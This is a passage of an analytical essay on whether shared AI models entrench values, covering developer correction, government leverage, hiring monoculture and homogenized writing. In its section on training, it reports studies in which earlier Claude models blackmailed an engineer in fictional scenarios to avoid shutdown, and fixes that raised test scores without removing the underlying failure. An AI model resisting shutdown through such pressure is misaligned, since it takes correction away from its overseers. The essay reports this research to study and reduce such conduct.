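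The order covers what agencies buy, so companies can still sell other models to the public. It also lets suppliers meet part of the requirement by disclosing their instructions, specifications or test results, which could make models easier to understand. But maintaining a separate version for one customer costs money, so a developer that wants federal contracts may adjust the model everybody uses instead. The US purchasing rule would then affect the advice the model gives people in other countries, such as families in Lagos.

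On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, concluded in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the government was in practice licensing models, although an executive order issued in June disclaimed any licensing requirement. The withdrawal did not change the models' values, but it showed developers that a government could take a model away from its users for weeks, which gives officials leverage over other changes they might want.

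A separate dispute concerned Anthropic's influence over its models. The company sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

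The majority's reasoning conflicts with the argument for openness, which depends on a developer being able to correct a model after people have started using it. A military customer has reason to fear that ability, because a supplier that can fix a model can also restrict it during an operation. Hospitals and foreign governments might reason the same way. If large customers insist on copies that the developer cannot alter, they will be safer from unwelcome changes but will miss the corrections.

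### Why a new text may not produce a new model

OpenAI and xAI made their fastest changes by rewriting instructions or restoring an earlier version. It is harder to change the values a model acts on when it has no such instructions. A developer can amend a model's constitution in an afternoon, but whether the model changes depends on how the two are connected.

In a talk at Yale Law School in March 2026, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who helped write Anthropic's constitution, distinguished two ways a model could be connected to its constitution. He was speaking for himself, not for the company. A model could treat the constitution as law. When the daughter asked about the ventilator, it would work out what the text requires and do that. Or a developer could use the text to form the model's character, so that the model acts on the values directly. If the constitution favours honesty, such a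 model is honest without consulting it. Carlsmith compares this model to someone whose parents raised him well, who doesn't go through life asking what his mother would want, and whose values don't automatically change if she changes her mind.

Suppose Anthropic added a sentence to the constitution asking for more weight on a patient's religious convictions. A model that treated the constitution as law should give the next devout family different advice. A model with a settled character would need more training, and the company would have to check that the training had worked. The model that treats the constitution as law therefore seems easier to correct. It is also easier to make worse, because a model that only follows a document will follow a bad amendment as readily as a good one. Carlsmith also suspects that training a model to be purely obedient to a text could give it the other traits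 of a person who would do anything a text said.

Anthropic currently takes the character approach. To keep the model correctable, its constitution gives the highest priority to not undermining legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct Claude. Claude may object to a decision and refuse to help with it, but it should not resist when Anthropic legitimately decides to retrain it or shut it down. If this works, Claude will not resist correction, but that does not ensure that the correction will have the intended effect.

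*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that its content "directly shapes Claude's behavior". But Carlsmith explains in his talk that Claude itself helps generate training data from the constitution, so a word such as "ethical" means, in practice, roughly what an existing model takes it to mean. An older model would likewise interpret a new sentence about religion according to its own understanding of religion. Anthropic does not publish that training data or all of its training methods, so a family that got the text changed could not trace how the change was used in training.

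Two experiments published in May 2026 show that training on such texts can work. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which specification the earlier documents discussed.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of training carry over to new situations. Earlier Claude models had behaved badly in fictional scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When they rewrote the examples so that the AI also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell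 to about 3%, and with a larger set of examples to about 1%.

They then got the same result from a different kind of data, using a set about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of temptation examples. In the new examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice, so the AI itself was never tempted. The model trained on this set also did better on a broader audit of misconduct. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a final step in which Claude revised each answer to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19%.

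Training on documents about the constitution, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in another test. The benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later training. But the models' answers about their own beliefs still differed from their answers about Claude's beliefs, so they had not fully adopted the character.

In this study, training on situations close to the test improved the test score without reducing misconduct on separate audits. Suppose the developer answers the university's complaint by training on hundreds of conversations about devout fathers and ventilators. The university repeats its test and finds the bias gone, but a Muslim woman asking about her mother's feeding tube may still get the old advice, and the university is now less likely to look for it. Kutasov and colleagues argue against such training where a failure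 is broad, because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to remove it.

Faster repairs could make this more common. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude, working autonomously, had found fixes for ten kinds of alignment failure without reducing the models' capabilities. The paper measured success by improvement on the benchmarks Claude was trying to improve, which is useful but leaves open how far each fix extends beyond them.

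Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, is less hopeful overall. Writing in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, he says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over in their tests, on older and mostly smaller models, while Lindsey describes how such efforts often turn out. His judgement should count for more in predicting whether an ordinary correction will hold.

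Both also deal mainly with conduct that almost everyone condemns, such as blackmailing engineers, so the researchers knew what success would look like. How much weight a model should give a dying man's faith is a question of degree, and a correction can go too far or not far enough. Nobody has shown that a developer can make a small adjustment of this kind and have it hold across all the situations in which families ask.

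### Copies the correction never reaches

Even a successful correction reaches only the copies that the developer controls. OpenAI lets other companies build on dated versions of its models, which stay fixed so that those companies' products don't change unexpectedly. A hospital using one of these versions in April 2025 would have avoided the flattering update, but it would also have missed any improvement. The original GPT-4o of May 2024 was due to remain available to other companies until 23 October 2026, eight months after ChatGPT's users lost the model. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the date when OpenAI will withdraw GPT-4o from other companies too.

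OpenAI can at least set such a date. The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, can publish a better version but can't make anyone install it. People also adapt these models and train new ones on their answers, so an old fault can pass into models whose users have never heard of the original.

Datasets offer a precedent for a correction that did not fully hold. Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan examined nearly 1,000 research papers for *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (2021). The datasets they followed included MS-Celeb-1M, Microsoft's set of about ten million photographs of well-known people, and DukeMTMC, which contained surveillance video from Duke University's campus. Their creators withdrew both in 2019 after criticism over privacy and consent, but researchers kept using them through copies and derived datasets. The creators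 had not clearly stated why the data should no longer be used, so some later users may not have known there was an objection.

Model weights spread in much the same way, though the comparison isn't exact. Researchers had a reason to keep using an old dataset, since it let them compare new results with earlier ones, whereas users of AI models usually have a reason to upgrade because newer models are more capable. Old copies may therefore fall out of ordinary use without a recall. They are likely to last longest where replacing software is expensive, as in a hospital's records system, or where people want the old behaviour. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some of the model's admirers were building their own versions before it disappeared.

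Open weights let some people change a model themselves, which ChatGPT's users can't do. A hospital with its own copy, for example, can change how the model discusses faith without asking anyone, and no distant company or government can change it back. But the change helps only that hospital's patients. A correction is therefore most likely to reach everyone when one company runs the model centrally, though that arrangement also gives everyone else the least control.

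### Easy to change and open to challenge

A value isn't entrenched if a company can replace it over a weekend, but the people affected can contest it only if they can get the company to act when it would prefer not to. In the April rollback, OpenAI came to agree with its critics within days, so that case doesn't show whether they could have forced a change. The retirement of GPT-4o is a real test, because OpenAI and the campaigners still disagreed at the end, and OpenAI's view prevailed.

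Carlsmith describes decisions about Claude's constitution as fairly informal, with discussions, an organisation chart and people who have the final say, much as at any private company. He suggests that Anthropic may need a more formal process as these decisions become more consequential. He would also like developers to publish every change to a constitution promptly, so that the public can protest if, for example, a company replaces the constitution's principles with an order to obey its chief executive. He acknowledges that a company could evade such a rule or ignore the protests.

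If a model is easy to change, a successful objection can also be easier to reverse. If the devout families persuaded the developer in March to give faith more weight, and the change worked, a new executive, a large customer or a government official could still ask for the old default back in September. The developer could restore it in a day, and the families might not find out until another university repeated the tests. To keep what they won, they would need notice of the second change and a hearing, before it took effect, with someone who had the authority to stop it.

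## Do shared algorithms turn away the same people everywhere?

Someone who gets an unfair answer from one institution can often try another. A family whose hospital refuses a treatment can ask a second hospital, and a rejected job applicant can apply to another firm. This remedy works even when the first institution won't admit a mistake or hear an objection. According to the first premise of the argument for entrenchment, a shared model removes this remedy because every institution relies on the same judgment and so rejects the same people.

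Most research on this premise concerns hiring, where software has screened applicants for years. An important difference between hiring and bedside advice is that a firm with one vacancy can hire only one person.

### Why a better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that a shared algorithm can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing goes suddenly wrong. The comparison with farming, by contrast, suggests that monoculture is dangerous only when something fails suddenly.

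In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each candidate has a true value that is the same for both firms, but neither firm can observe it. Each firm therefore relies on an imperfect ranking, either from its own recruiter or from an outside vendor's algorithm. The two recruiters' errors are independent. The algorithm is more accurate than a recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in random order. The first takes the top person on its list, and the second takes the highest-ranked person on its own list who is still available.

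A small example shows how this can go wrong. Three candidates are worth 200, 100 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Errors follow the Mallows model, one of the ranking models that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. Each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor below 1. If that factor is 0.5 for a recruiter and 0.46 for the algorithm, a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm 60%. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire.

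| | Rival uses its own recruiter | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own recruiter | 124.1 | 122.9 |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 127.7 | 123.6 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it. Each gets 123.6, but would have got 124.1 if both had kept their recruiters.

The loss comes from the firm that hires second. If it uses the same ranking as its rival, it gets the second candidate on the list because the rival has already hired the first. With its own recruiter, it would get an independent judgment. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result requires that when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the first candidate on either list is better on average than the second on the same list. It also requires that a firm does better against a less accurate rival, which more often leaves the best candidate available.

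Kleinberg and Raghavan's proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a recruiter. A firm whose rival uses this algorithm should keep its recruiter, since it gains independence and gives up no accuracy. As the algorithm improves, the firm reaches a point where it would do equally well with either. But a firm with a recruiter would do better if its rival used a recruiter too, so at that point both firms are better off with recruiters than with the same algorithm. If the algorithm is then slightly more accurate, each firm strictly prefers it, and both end up worse off than if they had both used recruiters. They compare this with Braess's paradox in road planning, in which a new road can slow down every driver.

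The loss is usually small. It is less than half a percent in the table and about 4% in one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's own examples. In another example, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. Under some assumptions about the errors, sharing an algorithm has no effect or helps.

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) shows that when firms choose their rankings selfishly, the people they hire are together worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement, for any number of firms and rankings. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) finds that firms do much better if they take account of their rivals' likely choices instead of all pursuing the same top-ranked candidates.

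The limit of one half holds only if, for any two candidates, a ranking is more likely to put the better one first. Random mistakes are compatible with this condition, but a ranking that reliably places good candidates from one group below weaker candidates from another violates it. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the loss has no upper limit if rankings can violate the condition to any degree. The result therefore offers the least reassurance about this kind of group bias, which is what worries critics of monoculture most.

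### An arbitrary rule that applies everywhere

These models measure the loss to employers, while Creel and Hellman (2021), in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, are concerned with the candidate. They argue that an arbitrary decision is not a moral problem in itself, except in special circumstances. An employer who interviews only people who applied on a Tuesday is foolish, but someone who applied on Monday can try elsewhere. The rule becomes serious when the same algorithm, or different algorithms built from the same data, applies it in many places, because a person may then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

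Hedden and Raghavan cite a case of this kind from Cathy O'Neil's book on harmful algorithms. Kyle Behm kept getting rejected for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

In later work, Creel bases the objection on whether people could reasonably reject a shared system. Those it shuts out everywhere can do so if a feasible, cheap alternative would shut out fewer people, not just different ones. Her preferred alternative is for each firm to add some randomness to its screening. On this view, people who are shut out everywhere have a complaint against the whole arrangement, even if no single employer did anything wrong.

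Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned the worry into a measurement. They take the share of people who fail with every decision-maker and divide it by the share who would do so if the failures were unrelated:

outcome homogenization = observed rate of failing everywhere ÷ (failure rate at the first × failure rate at the second × …)

Suppose 1,000 people each apply to the same three hospices, which refuse 50%, 40% and 30% of applicants. If the refusals were unrelated, 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 6% of the applicants, or 60 people, would get no place. If 120 people get no place, the measure is 120 / 60 = 2. It can't exceed 300 / 60 = 5 here, because the third hospice refuses only 300 people.

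The measure is designed not to depend on how common failure is. If three systems each fail 10% of people, all three would by chance fail the same one person in 1,000. If all three instead fail the same 20 people in 1,000, the measure is 20, although far fewer people suffer than in the hospice case. The measure can therefore reveal a small group that a high average accuracy would hide, but anyone comparing two systems also needs the number of people who are failed every time.

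*Picking on the Same Person* used the measure to test whether systems built from shared parts fail the same people. In one set of experiments, the researchers trained several simple models on census and credit records, for example to predict whether someone had a job or health insurance. The models either all learned from the same records or each learned from a separate sample. Sharing records generally made the outcomes more homogeneous, but error rates stayed almost identical, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. The effect was stronger for individuals than for racial groups, so an audit that compares only group averages could also miss it.

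Sharing a foundation model (a large model that developers adapt to many tasks) gave mixed results. In tests on photographs of celebrities, models trained from scratch failed the same people more often than models adapted from a shared one, contrary to the researchers' expectations. They suggest that the shared model's much broader training may have kept the adapted versions from learning the quirks of a narrow dataset. The adapted models' failures overlapped more when the researchers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a small final layer than when they retrained all of it. These models were tiny by current standards, and they sorted images and text rather than giving advice. But the results count against assuming that two services must fail the same people because both were built on one company's model.

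### Four million job applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real decisions, using records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for other firms. The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

Applicants played online games that measured traits such as trust, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees in the role played from how random people in its database played. On average, the model did not recommend 41.8% of applicants. Employers could still interview these people, but the average position drew 2,404 applications, so the researchers count a missing recommendation as a rejection.

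This was only a partial monoculture. Different positions usually had different models, and although 42 models served more than one employer, few people were assessed by the same model at two companies. But the models shared evidence, because pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them for any other position the person applied for in that time.

Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendation, as did 4% of those who applied for ten. If every application had an independent 41.8% chance of failing, the figures would be about 3% and one in 6,000. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on the rejection rate of each position, and the real figure exceeded it for every number of applications they examined. However, only 522 people applied exactly ten times, so the 4% is about 21 people. Most people in the data (84%) applied once.

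The researchers then ran the same analysis on an earlier experiment by Patrick Kline and colleagues, who had sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large American companies. No single vendor screened them all. The share of fictional applicants who heard back from no company was close to what would be expected by chance. With ten applications, for example, the expected share was 6.4% and the actual share was 3.2%, a difference well within random variation.

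Software can be rerun, so the researchers could also test what would have happened if people had applied elsewhere. They had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. Because people apply for far fewer than 495 jobs, the researchers then limited each person to positions linked to their actual choices by other people's applications. Under that limit, it took 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

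The study also looked for racial disparities. Under American guidelines, a selection process deserves scrutiny if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's and the gap is statistically significant. No group met those criteria when all positions were combined, as the company's own published audit had found, but the results were worse when each position was examined separately.

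| Applicants' race (self-reported) | Share recommended, all positions together | Positions that fail the test | Applicants who applied to at least one such position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 1.1% |

If every group applying to the failing positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, another 11,513 applications from Black applicants and 29,320 from Asian applicants would have passed. The games included no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model. In *Q&A* (Smith, 2026), Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a stand-in for race. Models that imitate a firm's current staff may also reproduce a workforce that was never very diverse. She stresses that the study has no causal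 evidence.

It also can't show that shared screening created these disparities. Kline and colleagues had found that 7% of positions in their experiment discriminated against applicants with distinctively Black names. The two figures measure different things, but they are close enough to show that bias can arise without a single vendor. About nine in ten positions passed the test for Black applicants, so the disparities don't mean that one group is turned away everywhere.

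### How much agreement is too much

The harder problem with the finding about individuals is that employers who judge independently will still agree about some applicants, because some really are less suitable. The chance baseline accounts for how selective each position is but not for how strong each applicant is.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a fifth of applicants are weak, and each employer independently rejects them 85% of the time and everyone else 31% of the time. The average rejection rate is then 41.8%, the same as at pymetrics. About 11% of people who apply for four positions are rejected for all four, and about 4% of those who apply for ten are rejected for all ten. These figures almost match the study's, even though the employers in this example share nothing. People who apply ten times may also be unluckier than most applicants, since those who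 find work tend to stop applying.

The comparison with Kline's experiment doesn't settle the matter either. His team designed its fictional applicants to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to reject the same ones. The hiring study acknowledges that it has no separate measure of applicants' quality and that this affects its finding on homogenization, but not the one on race.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, found the same difficulty in research on language models. Earlier studies had reported that different models agree more often than their accuracy would predict, but this was partly because the models all got the easy questions right. Jo and colleagues reanalysed two large sets of multiple-choice results, one covering 72 models and the other 451. When they allowed for differences in question difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared,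 and in some cases models agreed slightly less than expected.

This correction can also hide real monoculture. Researchers judge a question's difficulty by how many models get it wrong, so an error that all the models share makes the question look hard. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, the models seemed almost unrelated. Their similarity showed up only when the comparison included other companies' models. In that larger set, the agreement that remained after the correction tracked which company had built the models, which suggests some real monoculture.

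They advise analysts to use theory to decide which kinds of agreement to expect, to repeat the analysis with several reasonable baselines, and to explain any differences. In hiring, this means deciding whether an applicant's low score on the games counts as a fact about the applicant or as part of what the employers share. If the games measure ability well, most of the agreement is harmless. If they don't, the people who failed ten times were turned away by one bad test that many employers trusted. The pattern of rejections can't settle which is true, because a prejudice shared by every employer would make its victims look like weak applicants. The study didn't measure how well the games predict performance, so it supports the first premise without establishing it.

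### A fixed number of jobs

Hedden and Raghavan think the objection fails even if the algorithms agree. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people will go without work, whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) reaches the same conclusion in a model with many firms. Separate algorithms give every candidate more chances of a lucky high score, so the score needed to get a job rises to match.

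Their smallest example has three candidates, A, B and C, and two firms with one job each. Nobody knows anything about the algorithms, so every ranking is equally likely. If the firms share an algorithm, there are six possible rankings, and C goes without a job in the two that put C last, which is a probability of one third.

With separate algorithms, there are 6 × 6 = 36 pairs of rankings. C misses out if the firm that hires first ranks A top (two of its six rankings) and the other firm prefers B to C (three of its six), which gives 2 × 3 = 6 pairs. C also misses out in the six pairs where the first firm ranks B top and the second prefers A to C. C therefore goes without a job in 12 of the 36 pairs, again one third.

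Under separate algorithms, people can lose everywhere without ranking low on any list. Someone who comes second on every list gets nothing if each firm has a different favourite. In the example, a shared algorithm excludes only the people it ranks near the bottom. It is much less likely that 90 separate algorithms will all rank the same person near the bottom, but this doesn't mean that person is less likely to be excluded.

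Separate algorithms don't guarantee that the people turned away change from year to year either. Suppose one firm ranks the candidates A, B, C and the other ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B goes without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire C and A, and B goes without again. If the firms shared one ranking, the person turned away would change whenever the person ranked last did.

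This is a good answer to the claim that monoculture leaves more people unemployed, but a weaker answer to the claim that it leaves the wrong people unemployed, because it assumes that nobody knows anything about the algorithms. Suppose instead that one of the two algorithms always ranks C last and the other is neutral. C's risk of going without a job is 58% if the firms use one each and hire in random order, 100% if both use the biased one, and a third if both use the neutral one. The average risk when the firms share an algorithm is 67%, which is somewhat worse for C than when they use separate ones. But C's risk depends much more on which algorithm they share, so sharing increases both the harm a biased algorithm does to C and the benefit of correcting it.

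Hedden and Raghavan accept that monoculture would be worse for some group if every algorithm were extremely biased against one group or another. They also describe cases in which separate algorithms are worse, and they see no reason to think either kind of case is more realistic. The racial disparities at pymetrics are some evidence that biases vary from position to position, which neither kind of case models well.

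Applying more widely also improves people's chances under separate algorithms, but does little under a shared ranking. Since wealthier people can often apply more widely, a market with many algorithms may favour them. The 25 applications that pymetrics applicants would have needed are harder to complete for someone working two jobs than for someone whose parents pay the rent.

### Where places are not fixed

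Hedden and Raghavan point out that the reply depends on scarcity. Every film festival can give its prize to the same actor, so a shared ranking could leave one winner where separate juries would have honoured several. If firms hired everyone who scored above a fixed threshold, separate algorithms would also leave fewer people without work, because there would be more jobs.

Many of the decisions people might bring to an AI model resemble prizes more than jobs. If one family hears about comfort care first, other families can still get the same advice. The same is true when a model judges whether a symptom needs a scan or whether a complaint deserves an answer. Suppose three doctors each miss a certain illness in 10% of the patients who have it, and their mistakes are unrelated. If a patient with the illness sees all three, the chance that they all miss it is one in 1,000. If all three rely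 on the same model, and it misses the illness in the same 10% of patients each time, the chance stays at one in ten. Real doctors' mistakes overlap, so seeing more of them helps less than this, but nobody else has to lose for the patient to gain. Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work because these fields have a different structure.

Loans and university places look more like jobs, since lenders have limited money and universities have limited room. Competition can also restore some variety. A late-season festival that always honoured the same actor as earlier festivals would lose its audience, and a drug company gains little from pursuing a compound its rivals are all pursuing. But a hospital has no such reason to give families different advice from another hospital nearby.

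### Pooling many judgments into one

Hedden and Raghavan give more weight to the objection that a single algorithm wastes information. Recruiters with different information can identify good candidates better together than one of them could alone. But a monoculture could also use all of that information if its one algorithm were an ensemble, which combines the judgments of several algorithms. Hedden and Raghavan find it even more troubling that a shared system may never try unfamiliar candidates.

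They tested this with simulated hiring. Each of 1,000 candidates had a true value, and each firm saw an estimate of it with some random error. In the ordinary monoculture all firms shared one estimate, in the polyculture each firm had its own, and in the ensemble all firms shared the average of the separate estimates. Over 1,000 runs for each number of firms, the ensemble hired the best people on average, followed closely by the polyculture, with the ordinary monoculture somewhat further behind. The polyculture and the ensemble had the same information, but each decision in the polyculture used only a small part of it.

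An ensemble may take too much work. Someone has to build and maintain every algorithm in it, or ask every recruiter for an opinion, which removes much of the reason for using an algorithm. It also helps little if its members make the same mistakes, as models from rival companies sometimes do.

Averaging may not work for disagreements about values. In the simulation, every candidate has one true value and firms disagree only because they make errors, which averaging cancels. When advisers disagree because they care about different things, there may be no error to cancel. Suppose nine hospitals would advise comfort care for the man with pneumonia and a tenth, with a religious tradition, would advise the ventilator. His daughter could look for the tenth. But if every hospital used an ensemble of all ten that followed the majority, they would all recommend comfort care, and she could no longer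 find the advice her father would have wanted, even though the ensemble included the tenth hospital. To prevent this, the ensemble would have to report the disagreement instead of resolving it.

### Second opinions and shared records

If two hospitals use the same model with similar instructions, a second opinion from the other hospital is not an independent review, because both answers come from the same defaults even though the wording may differ. Agreement between them could easily reassure the family more than it should, particularly if neither hospital mentions which model it uses. To test the first answer, the daughter would need an opinion that might give her father's faith a different weight, such as one from a chaplain, a doctor working without AI or a model with different values.

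The pymetrics applicants faced a stricter version of this. Someone who played the games poorly on a bad day couldn't replay them for 330 days. In the meantime, every position that used the system relied on those same results, even though different employers used different models. A right to retake the test or ask for a human review would have helped applicants more than having more employers to apply to.

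Yet a shared system makes a pattern of rejection easier to document. Because one company held the records, the researchers could follow the same person from employer to employer, which they could not have done with 156 separate sets of files. They could also rerun the decisions. This access let them find racial disparities that an audit of the combined figures had missed, and they recommend that regulators test each position separately. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, but its guidance appears to let a vendor merge the data from all its clients, which would hide the same disparities.

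Researchers need the vendor's permission to gather such evidence. Pymetrics shared its data voluntarily and could not veto the findings, but the researchers' access ended in December 2025. They worry that their results will discourage other companies from sharing data, and they suggest that legislators consider requiring access for researchers. Bana says that most hiring vendors keep their data private. An applicant with ten rejections can't tell from her own letters whether she was unlucky, unsuitable or the victim of a bad test. She would need to see other applicants' results, which the vendor has no duty to show her.

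## Does a shared model narrow what people write and value?

A model that gives advice or helps with writing can influence what its users think, whereas a hiring algorithm can turn people away without changing their views. The second premise of the argument for entrenchment is that users' views narrow towards those of the model.

Studies of this question often conflate four kinds of similarity. Suppose a thousand families use one model to write to their hospitals about a dying parent. The letters might share wording, such as thanks for "compassionate care", or an idea, such as a request for a hospice bed. They might cover the same topics, with all of them mentioning pain and none mentioning cost. Or they might appeal to the same values, with every letter citing the patient's comfort and none citing his faith. Wording can vary independently of the request, so two letters in almost the same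 words can ask for opposite treatments. Even if the letters matched in all four ways, it would take separate evidence to show what the families believe.

### Similar wording and similar ideas

Convergence is best established for wording. Sourati and colleagues analyzed 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex without changing its core content, according to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026). *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) reports that traces of an author's native language have faded from research abstracts since language models came into use, and that they faded further when the researchers had a model rewrite the abstracts. The researchers treat that second result as an upper bound, because real authors don't run every abstract through the same model.

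Wording is easier to separate from ideas in computer code than in prose. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, studied 61,565 entries to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site where programmers compete to solve the same problem. He first looked at the random seed, a number that makes a program involving chance give the same result each time. Which number is used hardly matters, and many programmers had long chosen 42, a joke from a Douglas Adams novel. Among entries that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from roughly 42% when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 to 92% in May 2026.

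Burtch then measured the similarity of entries within each contest in two ways. One compared the literal code, such as the names of variables. The other used a model that places programs close together when they do similar things. He tested both measures on artificial programs that combined five methods with five naming styles, and each detected what it was meant to. After ChatGPT's release, the literal code became more alike, but he found no significant change in how similar the methods were. The pattern was the same among people who had competed before ChatGPT existed, so an influx of beginners doesn't explain it.

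The convergence was strongest in routine parts of the code, such as loading data and drawing charts, and absent from the commands that call machine-learning algorithms. Burtch's explanation is that people tell the assistant which method they want and leave the rest to it, so their methods stay varied while the rest of the code settles on the model's defaults. The number 42 is therefore evidence only that programmers take suggestions from the same source, not that they think alike. Conversely, people whose writing varies may still think alike, since one idea can be expressed in many ways.

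The evidence that methods stayed diverse is weaker than the evidence about wording. One of Burtch's two tests of methods is too imprecise to rule out a decline in diversity as large as the one in literal code, though the other clearly distinguishes the two. Contests with more AI-written comments also had somewhat more similar methods, an association about half as strong as the one for literal code. Kaggle also rewards people for finding something their rivals missed. The daughter has no such incentive, and when she asks what the family should do, she delegates the kind of choice that the programmers kept for themselves.

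People who take ideas from a model seem to produce more similar work. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* cites an experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which model-generated ideas improved individual stories but made the stories more alike. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (2026) cites a study of 2,200 college-admissions essays in which human essays added two to eight times as much variety to the collection as essays by GPT-4. That study compares people with a model writing alone, so it shows how narrow the model's own output was. A student who edits a model's draft may restore some of the variety.

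### Topics that drop out

Missing topics are harder to notice than repeated phrases. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) looked for missing topics in AI models' answers about climate change. They compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions from the same eight families of open models. They gave each model 64 differently worded requests for solutions, 50 times each. They also tested some commercial models and one specialised in climate questions, collecting 92,800 answers in total, which they sorted into 48 topics.

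Peter and colleagues found that post-training narrowed the range of climate solutions in the answers, with some gaining prominence and others losing it. A typical request was for the best solution in one sentence, which would make any adviser leave out most options. The study also measured only what models wrote. To connect this with users, the researchers rely on agenda-setting, a theory from mass-media research that the prominence of an issue influences how much the public cares about it.

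In the hospital case, doctors have a third option between the ventilator and comfort care, which is to try the ventilator for a few days and stop if the man doesn't improve. If the model rarely mentioned this option, few families would ask for it, and the rest wouldn't know they had anything to complain about.

### Values in rewritten comments

*LLMs Homogenize Values in Constructive Arguments on Value-Laden Topics* (Shahid, Zhang and Vashistha, 2026) measured values directly, with 465 participants in India and the United States. In the study, 234 people each wrote a comment in a hostile online thread about same-sex marriage or Islam. GPT-4 rewrote every comment to be constructive, which the instructions defined as respectful, fact-based, balanced and thoughtful. Another 51 people each wrote two comments and chose their own rewriting instructions, for a total of 336 pairs of original and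 rewritten comments. GPT-4 labelled the values in each comment using Schwartz's scheme, and two of the researchers checked all the labels.

The table shows each value's share of the labels before and after rewriting. In this scheme, universalism means concern for equality and social justice, and benevolence means concern for other people's welfare.

| Value | All comments, before | All comments, after | Opponents of same-sex marriage, before | Opponents of same-sex marriage, after |
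|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 10.0% | 5.0% | 29.9% | 9.4% |
| Security | 18.2% | 10.6% | 14.4% | 3.1% |
| Conformity | 6.3% | 2.4% | 12.4% | 3.1% |
| Benevolence | 12.1% | 21.2% | 8.0% | 22.7% |
| Universalism | 29.6% | 42.7% | 16.9% | 44.5% |

The size of the change, φ, is 0 when the mix of values is the same before and after. It was 0.24 for all comments, a small effect, but 0.32 for critics of Islam and 0.45 for opponents of same-sex marriage. Comments supporting Islam did not change significantly.

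The request for a constructive tone explains some of this, since a balanced comment will probably say more about tolerance, but it doesn't explain why the rewriting often changed the writer's position. Among opponents' comments whose values changed, 91% became more neutral or supportive. One Indian participant argued that gay marriage should not be legal because it would harm the country's heritage, and GPT-4 turned this into an argument for legalising it, even though the instructions had told the model which side the writer was on.

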